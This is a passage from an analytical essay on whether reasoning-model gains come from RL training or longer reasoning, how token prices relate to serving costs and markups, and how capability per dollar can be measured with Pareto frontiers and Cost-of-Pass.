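The assumption about the base model matters less. If Anthropic built 3.7 Sonnet on something better than 3.5 Sonnet, some of the six points on MATH level 5 came from the base model and RL contributed even less. Ord notes that this would strengthen his case that RL alone adds little. It wouldn't change the division between better methods and longer reasoning, because a better base model also comes from better methods or more training.

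Part of the disagreement with Ho and Berg comes from what each analysis counts as training. Their estimate counts all the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. By that count, training accounts for roughly 12 of the 34 points on MATH level 5, or about a third. Much of the remaining difference presumably comes from measuring in compute instead of points, since on the S-shaped curve the same gain in points corresponds to different amounts of compute at different scores.

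The most serious limitation is that the analysis covers only one pair of models from one company. Ord suggests repeating it for other developers and, more importantly, for successive generations of reasoning models. Outsiders can't cleanly isolate the effect of RL between generations, because a new release also includes other improvements.

### Tests with reasoning turned off

Several tests from 2026 directly measure the gain from longer reasoning, to which Ord attributes the larger part of the total gain, by comparing the same model with its reasoning on and off. The results vary widely. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

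A model may still reason when its reasoning setting is off. One explanation in *ReasonLab* for the sixfold difference is that some models already do much of their reasoning while writing an ordinary answer. Turning the setting on would then mostly make that reasoning visible, and add less to it. Such a model would seem to owe little of its performance to longer reasoning, whatever it had learned to do in training.

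Raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families, but the models used little of the larger budget. At this medium setting, they wrote 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question on average, or 7% to 20% of the limit. An analyst who put the budget into f(c) instead of the tokens written would wrongly conclude that an eightfold increase in reasoning had almost no effect.

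Open-weight models show larger gains. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The median gain from switching it on was 20.6 points for NVIDIA's Nemotron models and 12 points for Z.ai's GLM models. Models that scored higher without reasoning tended to gain less (rank correlation −0.69). Better models may need less explicit reasoning, but they also have less room to improve, since a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points.

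The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) measured how much accuracy models gained per added token, relative to their results without reasoning. This return fell as reasoning effort rose, even when accuracy kept improving. At the highest effort settings, the return was still good on AIME, a mathematics competition, but small on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on recalled knowledge. In some cases, a higher setting lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

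OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how uneven the returns can be within one model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score and a running time for each effort setting:

| Effort | Intelligence Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |

According to its *Comparison of Models*, Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing output tokens by output speed, so they are a rough guide to token use. Going from low to medium roughly doubles the time and adds 9 points, while going from extra high to max also doubles it but adds only 2.

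Comparisons between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, give a very different result from Ord's. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra beat Sol by 6 points at max effort on an earlier version of its Intelligence Index while using fewer tokens, so longer reasoning can't account for any of that gain. Even at medium effort, Astra scored 50, against 47 for Sol at max. On the company's separate index of coding agents, Astra scored 7 points higher than Sol with a third of the tokens. These comparisons control for token use but not for dollar cost, and Astra's higher token price could reflect a larger model.

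An Anthropic comparison from November 2025 supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with 48% fewer output tokens, according to Anthropic figures in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Opus would presumably have scored higher with Sonnet's token budget, so the training-first split would credit the better model with more than 4.3 points and subtract some for the shorter reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2025) also tested both models with reasoning off, and Opus led by 60 to 50. Turning reasoning on raised Opus to 70, a gain as large as its lead over Sonnet without reasoning. But Opus belongs to Anthropic's more expensive line of models, and its lead may come partly from size.

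Effort settings can also change which model ranks higher. In the November 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and second at its two highest effort settings. GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort is third, ahead of Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anyone who compared only Astra at max with Fable at high would conclude that OpenAI had the better model.

None of these tests fully replicates Ord's analysis, because none has both a known base model and scores for an old and a new model over a shared range of token counts. But together they suggest that 82% is a poor general estimate. Ord measured the move from ordinary models to reasoning models, when answers became ten or thirty times as long. When both models already reason at length, the newer one can improve on the older one while writing less.

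### How much RL it takes to replace longer reasoning

If RL made models much better at a fixed answer length, developers could keep improving them without raising the cost of each task. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that RL is a very inefficient way to get such gains. He relies mainly on OpenAI's o1 charts, which plot AIME scores against RL compute and against inference compute.

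Although the compute axes have no numbers, Ord judged that both were logarithmic and covered a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was therefore about half as steep. Suppose each tenfold increase in inference adds b points and each tenfold increase in RL adds b/2. Multiplying inference by k then has the same effect as multiplying RL by m when

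b × log10(k) = (b/2) × log10(m), so m = k²

A developer would need 10,000 (100²) times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference, and about ten times more to match three times more inference.

Ord found similar slopes elsewhere. In a chart from the launch of o3, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3's results, as the formula predicts. Ord also noted that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI hadn't said how much RL it used for GPT-5, so this comparison can't confirm the formula.

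Scaling up RL can still be worth the cost while RL is a small part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises RL from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training, so the total training cost grows by about 9%. If that improves the model as much as tripling the tokens it uses on every task, a developer with many customers will pay for it. But once RL costs as much as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded in October 2025 that RL could not be scaled up cheaply for much longer and that most further gains from compute would have to come from longer reasoning.

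Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the RL data is too thin for such a strong conclusion. The charts have few points and no numbers on the axes, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The result is also sensitive to rounding. At Ord's own reading of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, adding 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much compute. The figure reaches 10,000 only if the slope is rounded to exactly half.

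Better RL methods could change the figure even more. Denain cites a study in which a newer training recipe gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL method. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its RL line and the inference line stayed the same, scaling RL by 100 times would help as much as scaling inference by 100 times. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI achieved this. But Denain thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the training bill, and that better tasks and training environments have probably improved RL since.

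Denain agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference often seems cheaper than more RL. But RL also lets models do some tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any number of tokens. For these tasks there is no exchange rate, because no value of k in the formula would match the RL. Denain adds that models usually do these new tasks by writing more, so the customer still pays for the extra tokens.

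### Turning long reasoning into training

An ability that first depends on long reasoning may later need much less of it. Developers can train later models on solutions that earlier ones produced, and Denain points out that they can also train models to reason more concisely. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was substantially less wordy than 3.7 Sonnet. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached about 27% with about 5 million output tokens, whereas o4-mini had needed about 43 million eight months earlier.

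The split between training and inference depends on when the analyst measures it. Suppose a model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens and 70% with 30,000. Its developer trains a successor on its best long solutions, and the successor scores 60% with 1,000 tokens. Comparing the two models at 1,000 tokens shows a 20-point gain from training. But those 20 points came from long reasoning that the developer paid for earlier, and an analyst who had looked only at the first model would have attributed them to inference.

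Comparing the ordinary model V3 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with its reasoning model R1 would understate what reasoning contributed. Ho and Berg explain that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 had already learned from a reasoning model.

A developer can compress only so much reasoning in this way. Denain warns that very small models may never become strong general agents, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Heavily distilled models also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so their scores may exaggerate how much of the original model's ability they retain.

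### The trend before and after reasoning models

Trends over a longer period might show what reasoning models changed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fits one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line starts with o1-mini in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises 6 points a year.

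The two lines overlap for about five months, which allows reasoning models to be compared with non-reasoning models of the same period. The reasoning line was nearly 5 points higher in September 2024 and about 8 points higher by the end of February 2025. This gap helps rule out the simplest objection, that the whole field had sped up and the labels made no difference. The best reasoning models also went on improving quickly.

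But neither line holds token use or spending fixed. Reasoning models had more RL and wrote longer answers, so the faster rise includes both effects and their interaction. Developers also changed their data, tools and training budgets during these years. The comparison also can't show how non-reasoning models would have progressed after GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model.

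Some of the records came from unusually expensive models. Five of the 13 models on the reasoning line are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute per answer than the standard ones. Epoch's data includes both versions:

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
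| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The standard versions' scores alone rose by 11.6 points between April 2025 and April 2026, so the Pro versions don't explain most of the trend. But Pro's advantage grew from about half a point to three points, which could mean that newer models make better use of extra compute or that OpenAI gave the Pro versions more of it. The uncertainty on each score is several points, so the differences are only suggestive. The standard versions may also have used more tokens with each release.

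The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimated that the trend changed in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. The index rose about 8 points a year before the change and 15 afterwards. The estimate may be imprecise, but if it is right, publicly available reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

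The acceleration may not extend to every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it on three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A fourth measure, built from the coding test WeirdML V2, showed steady progress instead. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. The limit on attempts may also keep newer models from benefiting much from extra tokens. Or the data may be too sparse to reveal an acceleration, since WeirdML's results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

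## What the price of a token does and does not reveal

Converting tokens into dollars requires a price, and several things that customers can't see go into one. A seller rents or owns chips, uses some chip time to produce each token, and then adds a markup:

price per token = chip rent per second × chip-seconds per token × (1 + markup)

The markup is negative if the seller charges less than the chips cost.

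### From the chip to the token

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how much chip time a token takes. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory and perform about two arithmetic operations per weight. One reading can serve every user in the batch, the group of requests that the chips handle together, but the chips must repeat the arithmetic for each user. In the simplest version of the model, the slower step sets the pace:

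chip-seconds per token = the larger of
(a) bytes of weights ÷ (users in the batch × memory speed)
(b) 2 × number of weights ÷ arithmetic speed

Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, each normally stored in two bytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes and perform a quadrillion operations per second, and Erdil assumes that it rents for $2 an hour. With only one user, reading the weights would cost about $24 per million tokens, while the arithmetic would cost 8 cents. With 300 users sharing each read, reading the weights would also cost about 8 cents per million tokens. The same model on the same chips can therefore cost 300 times as much per token with one user as with 300.

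Faster output also costs more. A seller can split a model across more chips, so that each chip has less to read and the user gets text sooner. But the chips then spend more time exchanging data, and the seller has to shrink the batch to keep that time down. In Erdil's full cost model, which includes these delays, Llama 3 70B costs about $0.70 per million tokens when each user receives 83 tokens a second, compared with $0.11 if the chips were always busy with arithmetic.

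The cost of a token depends on both the model's total number of weights and the number it uses on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on each token, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). That reduces the arithmetic 18-fold, but different users' tokens need different weights, so with a large batch the chips still read nearly all the weights. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens and Llama 3 70B $0.27 at a similar speed, although DeepSeek-V3 uses about half as many weights per token. Even a customer who knew the number of active weights therefore couldn't infer the cost from that number alone.

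Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. Erdil estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output. Long prompts make output more expensive because the chips must reread stored data about the prompt for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, that rereading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens when the prompt is 100,000 tokens long.

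List prices only roughly follow these costs. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, so customers with short requests probably help pay for the long ones. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens.

### One model at several prices

Better software can lower the cost of a model that has learned nothing new. One method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, so the chips have less to read. This is what Erdil estimates for Llama 3 70B:

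| Bits per weight | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.70 | 83 |
| 8 | $0.37 | 99 |
| 4 | $0.23 | 122 |

By rounding a model's numbers coarsely, a seller could cut the price by two thirds and deliver text faster, but the rounding can make the answers slightly worse. Speculative decoding avoids that risk because it leaves the probabilities of the large model's output unchanged. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and rejects some. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B and raises its cost per token by 12%.

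Developers also sell one model at several speeds. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed these prices per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Batch (the customer waits for results) | $4 | $20 |
| Standard | $8 | $40 |
| Fast | $16 | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $24 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $48 | $240 |

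On 1 March, the ultrafast price will double although the model stays the same. The premium for speed can also fall abruptly. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only twice on Opus 4.8. It may have found a cheaper way to deliver the speed or accepted a smaller markup.

### Higher bills at the same list price

A customer wants some amount of text read and written, and pays for tokens:

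cost of a job = price per token × tokens per word × words read and written

A developer can change the second term by replacing the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. In spring 2026, the newsletter upcurious reported in *How Agentic Work Broke Token Pricing* that Anthropic had done this with Claude Opus 4.7, raising bills by up to 35%. According to Anthropic's price page, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but the newer tokenizer may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. At most, this is equivalent to raising the prices to $6.75 and $33.75. Anthropic says the tokenizer also contributed to the model's better performance, so part of the extra cost may have paid for that improvement.

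The tokenizer change also affects later comparisons. By October, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, 20% less per token than Opus 4.6. But if Opus 5.5 still uses the newer tokenizer, any text that now takes over 25% more tokens costs more than it did with Opus 4.6. Comparing token prices across developers has the same problem, because a million of one company's tokens may hold more text than a million of another's.

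Longer reasoning produces more words. Running Artificial Analysis' index on GPT-5.5 cost $1,199 at medium effort and $3,357 at extra high, according to upcurious. If a developer raised the default from medium to extra high, customers who never change the setting would pay 2.8 times as much.

The cache usually lowers the bill. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, 10% of the input price each time the model rereads it. Storage costs sellers money because long conversations fill the chips' fast memory and, as SemiAnalysis explains, sellers have to move some of the data to slower memory and disks. But the discounts for rereading have grown. Anthropic charges 5% of the input price on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.1, and OpenAI lowered its rate from 10% on GPT-6 Astra to 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

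For agents, the price of cached input matters more than the headline price. Suppose an agent reads 100 million tokens and writes 1 million, about the ratio in Fable 5.2's index run, and 95% of the reading comes from the cache. At OpenAI's standard prices, with new text cached for 30 minutes, the job costs $207.50 on GPT-6 Astra and $128 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The bill falls by 38%, although the basic input and output prices fell by only 20%. Without caching, the job would cost $840 on the newer model.

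The harness determines how much input the agent reads. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to every request to describe the tools to the model. Over 200 requests to Claude Opus 5, these descriptions would cost $6.60, or about 66 cents if they were read from the cache. The amount of input can also differ between harnesses doing the same work. According to upcurious, SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read roughly 25% more input per output token than OpenAI's Codex on equivalent coding tasks.

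### List prices in 2025 and 2026

The same newsletter reported that GPT-5.5's token prices were double GPT-5.4's. OpenAI's *API Pricing* confirms GPT-5.4's prices of $2.50 for input and $15 for output, but the GPT-5.5 prices of $5 and $30 come from upcurious. The prices of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 come from a price tracker, UsagePricing (2026), and the rest come from the developers' own price lists. All are standard prices per million tokens.

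| Model | On sale by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
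| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The $4 price for GPT-5.6 Sol may be a temporary discount. OpenAI offered promotional pricing on that model until the end of November, and the vendor Yotta Labs (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's launch price as double the previous flagship's list rate, which would put that list rate at $5.

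OpenAI's flagship input price rose eightfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and its output price rose fivefold. But OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in 2024, more than GPT-6 Astra, so a chart that began with o1 would show a steep fall before the rise. Anthropic's highest prices fell by two thirds with Opus 4.5 and then doubled with Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 still costs about half as much per token as Opus 4 did.

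Part of OpenAI's increase also comes from selling a new, more expensive tier above the old one. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same output price as GPT-5. A customer could therefore get a newer model at roughly the 2025 rate.

Du looked for a trend in input prices from 2020 to early 2026. Prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-priced models about every 1.6 years, but a steady decline explained only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The flagship result is hard to interpret because Du defined a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. If a developer cut its best model's price to $2, the model would move into the middle tier, and the cut would not appear as a fall in flagship prices.

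### Whether the more expensive models were larger or better

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, so the evidence on size is indirect. Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher token price. At that rate, a model that cost ten times as much to train would sell for 2.7 times as much per token. But training cost explained only about a fifth of the variation in price, and the relationship was borderline statistically significant.

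Output speed is another possible clue. By Erdil's rule of thumb, the speed at which a seller can serve an ordinary model falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large would run half as fast. But sellers can also choose the speed. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, so the speed an outsider measures depends as much on Anthropic's settings as on the model.

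Price is a poor guide to quality, even within one company. In Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on 11 of the 12 measures that compare them directly, although its input and output tokens cost 60% less. GPT-5.5, at roughly twice GPT-5.4's price, scored about two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

OpenAI argues that a higher token price can still be good value. It says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, and that this lowers the cost per task. Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index, but OpenAI's claim could still hold for work that Sol would need several attempts to finish.

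Some of the pricing looks like a response to competitors. Willison pointed out that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same price as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In November, OpenAI also matched GPT-6.2 Astra's prices to those of Fable 5.2, which had come out about a week earlier. Two companies with different models are unlikely to have identical costs, so at least one was probably matching the other. These matches don't show how much of the price was markup, but the price doublings of 2026 are weak evidence that the models had doubled in size or running cost.

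### Growing capacity and a falling average

The supply of inference capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold. The capacity estimate combines chip sales with a new Epoch AI index of how well each chip runs models. The index includes memory and the connections between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In Erdil's model, these parts keep arithmetic units waiting, so counting operations alone would miss much of the improvement.

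More capacity lowers prices only if demand grows more slowly, and demand seems to have kept up. Monthly rents in November rose by 4.4% for Nvidia's A100 chip, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the newer B200, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Rising rents for chips as old as the A100 suggest a shortage. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, weekly use rose from just over 20 trillion tokens in April, by upcurious's count, to 210 trillion in late November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and some of its growth may be use that moved from other marketplaces.

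Yet the EconoTimes article also reports that the average price of a token, weighted by each model's token sales, fell by 39% from October to November, while paid use rose by 79% and spending by 8%. EconoTimes interprets these figures as a sign of sharper price competition but names no source for them. Two days later, EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reported a similar series, attributed to OpenRouter, in which the average price fell by 83% between early January and mid-November. OpenRouter is therefore probably the source of the 39% figure too. But in the later article's most recent four-week comparison, use rose by 39% and spending was flat, which implies a price fall of about 28%, so the two articles must at least cover different periods.

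An average like this can fall without any seller cutting a price. Suppose customers buy 50 million tokens from an expensive model at $10 per million and 50 million from a cheap one at $0.60. The next month, they buy the same amount from the expensive model but 129 million from the cheap one. Total use rises 79%, spending rises from $530 to $577, and the average price falls 39%, from $5.30 to $3.23 per million. If some customers had also switched to the cheap model, the average would have fallen further. An index that kept the mix of models fixed would show no change.

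Something like this probably happened in November. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded every listed price on the service once a day. Of 374 paid models, 309 kept the same price all month. The others had 129 price cuts and 123 increases, and about half of those changes returned a model to a recent price. EconoTimes reports higher use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash over the same period. The overfeed.news count gives every model equal weight, so without sales figures for each model, we can't rule out that a large cut to one very popular model lowered the average.

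The changing mix also undermines EconoTimes' estimate of price elasticity, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Elasticity is supposed to measure how much more people buy because a price has fallen, but here the average price may have fallen because people bought more of the cheap models.

Competition seems to affect the prices of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. Between late August and mid-November, 97% of the price changes on OpenRouter were for open-weight models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026). The developer of a closed model usually keeps its launch price, so the list price can stay the same for months while the cost of serving the model changes.

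### Margins and subsidies

Some critics argue that all of these prices are artificially low because investors are covering the developers' losses. If so, falling prices would be weak evidence of technical progress, and customers could face large increases once the money ran out.

However, a company's losses don't show that it sells tokens below cost. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Such spending normally covers training and research as well as serving customers. A developer could make money on every token and still lose money overall because it was spending investors' money to build the next model.

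Independent hosts provide the best public evidence that prices cover the cost of serving. They sell open-weight models that they didn't train, so they have less reason than a developer to accept losses to increase a model's market share. Using 2024 prices, Erdil found that a leading host charged between one and two times its estimated chip rent for Llama 3 models.

A rough calculation suggests the same for closed models. Erdil estimates that serving the original GPT-4 on H100s cost about $4.53 per million output tokens, based on a published report of its design. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard output price is $40 per million, so it would have to cost nearly nine times as much to serve before OpenAI lost money on those tokens. That is possible, especially with long prompts, and the estimate assumes well-used chips. But OpenAI charges customers who can wait $20 for the same tokens, which would make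 little sense if $40 barely covered the cost.

Subscriptions provide better evidence of subsidy. According to upcurious, the coding company Cursor replaced its unlimited plans with capped and metered ones in 2025, after heavy users of coding agents consumed far more compute than the plans allowed for. A customer on a flat monthly plan can easily use more compute than the fee covers, and light users or investors make up the difference. Promotional token prices may also fall below cost, but they could equally just reduce the profit.

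The lowest prices are the most disputed. DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that o1's price mostly reflected market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. The newsletter upcurious interprets the low price of another Chinese open-weight model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, in almost the opposite way. It calls $1 for input and $3 for output a market-entry price that the developer will raise later. Du's argument depends on DeepSeek making a profit and on o1 costing about as much to run as R1, while upcurious offers no cost figures. Open weights allow a partial test, since independent hosts would struggle to match a price far below cost.

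A seller can cut its markup only so far. If chips account for 20% of the price and the seller gives up its whole margin, the price falls fivefold. Selling at half of cost would bring the total drop to tenfold, but the seller couldn't repeat either step. The MIT group estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten every year, and a decline that fast must soon depend on lower costs. Over a single release, though, a change in markup could easily explain all of a 20% price cut or a doubling.

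## Ways to measure capability per dollar

A token price can change while the model stays the same, so analysts who want to track progress compare scores with the cost of whole tasks. They have several ways of doing this, and the choice can decide which model looks best. Suppose three invented models, Small, Medium and Large, take the same benchmark at different effort settings:

| Model and effort | Cost per task | Score | On the frontier? |
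|---|---|---|---|
| Small, low | $0.02 | 20% | yes |
| Small, high | $0.10 | 30% | yes |
| Medium, low | $0.20 | 45% | yes |
| Large, low | $0.80 | 62% | yes |
| Medium, high | $1.00 | 60% | no |
| Large, medium | $2.00 | 73% | yes |
| Large, high | $5.00 | 80% | yes |

Cost per task is the average bill for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. It helps customers set a budget, and it includes expenses that a token price leaves out. For example, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, cost more to run through Artificial Analysis' index than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But cost per task doesn't measure quality, so a model that gave up immediately would look best.

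The cost-performance frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of options that no other option beats on both cost and score. Only Medium at high effort is off it here, because Large at low effort scores two points more for 20 cents less. Analysts can read the frontier in two directions:

fixed-score price = lowest cost per task among options that score at least s
fixed-budget score = highest score among options that cost at most b per task

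The best option then depends on the values of s and b:

| Measure | Best option |
|---|---|
| Fixed-score price at 40% | Medium, low ($0.20) |
| Fixed-score price at 60% | Large, low ($0.80) |
| Fixed-budget score at $0.10 | Small, high (30%) |
| Fixed-budget score at $1 | Large, low (62%) |
| Fixed-budget score at $5 | Large, high (80%) |

A fixed-score price shows how cheap an existing ability has become, but it can't capture a new ability because there is no price until some model reaches the score. The price can also fall misleadingly if developers train small models on questions much like those in an old benchmark. A fixed-budget score captures new abilities, but only those that fit the budget. An analyst also has to decide whether b limits the average cost per task or the cost of each task, since a model that averages $1 a task may cost $20 on a few hard ones.

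Suppose Large's developer releases a successor that scores 85% for $15 a task. The record rises by five points and the cost of setting it triples, but the fixed-score price at 60% and the fixed-budget score at $1 do not change. The release would count as expensive progress by the record, but as no progress by either of the other two measures.

Being on the frontier is also only weak evidence that a model is good value. A model that costs twice as much as its rival and scores half a point higher is on it, even if the half point is noise. Small at high effort is on it too, but a customer could score slightly higher, about 31%, for the same 10 cents by sending a random 44% of tasks to Medium at low effort and the rest to Small at low effort.

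Plotting score against budget for each model gives more information than any of these measures. The frontier is the upper edge of all the curves, so it shows the best result available at each budget but not why that result improved. Plotting each model's curve takes many runs, though, and the high-budget runs are the most expensive.

### Why points per dollar favour weak models

The most obvious measure of capability per dollar is the score divided by the cost. Small at low effort ranks first with 1,000 points per dollar, although it fails four out of five tasks, while Large at high effort gets only 16. Costs vary far more than scores: the most expensive option costs 250 times as much as the cheapest but scores only four times as high. As a result, ranking the options by points per dollar gives the same order as ranking them from cheapest to most expensive. On this measure, a program that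 guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would beat every language model on sale, because it would score 50% for practically nothing.

Some real cases are nearly as extreme. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but cost about $3,000 per puzzle. Even if Vakde's 67 cents had paid for only one puzzle, the small model would have scored over 2,000 times as many points per dollar. The result is interesting for what it shows about learning from few examples, but the model can only do these puzzles.

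Cost per success looks like a better measure:

cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability R, a customer needs 1/R attempts on average to get one success. Medium at low effort costs 20 cents per attempt and succeeds 45% of the time, so a success costs about 44 cents on average. This holds if the attempts are independent and the customer can recognise a right answer and stop.

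However, when an analyst puts a benchmark's average score into the formula, the result is the reciprocal of points per dollar. It ranks the models in the same order, with Small at low effort first at 10 cents per success. That price also doesn't apply to any task that Small never solves, however many times it is run.

### Cost-of-Pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, avoid this problem by doing the division separately for each problem. For model m and problem p, they define

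v(m, p) = C(m, p) ÷ R(m, p)

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it is right. If the model never solves the problem, R is zero and the cost is infinite. To keep the average finite, they add a human expert as another option. The frontier cost of a problem is the lowest v of any model or the expert's fee, whichever is less, and the cost for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

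Suppose a model costs 10 cents per attempt and always solves one problem but never solves another, while an expert charges $10 to solve either. The model's average score is 50%, so its average cost is 20 cents per success. The problem-by-problem method gives 10 cents for the first problem and $10 for the second, which needs the expert. The average is $5.05, which is what a customer who wants both problems solved would pay per correct answer.

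Erol and colleagues estimated the experts' fees from the qualifications a problem needs, typical pay and the time it takes. For AIME, the mathematics competition, the contest rules allow 12 minutes per problem. They assumed that a qualified expert is nearly always right. They then tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows some of the results, in average dollars per correct answer for a customer who has one model and an expert to fall back on:

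| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.16 | $18.58 | $1.31 | $10.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.14 | $10.43 | $1.13 | $8.67 |
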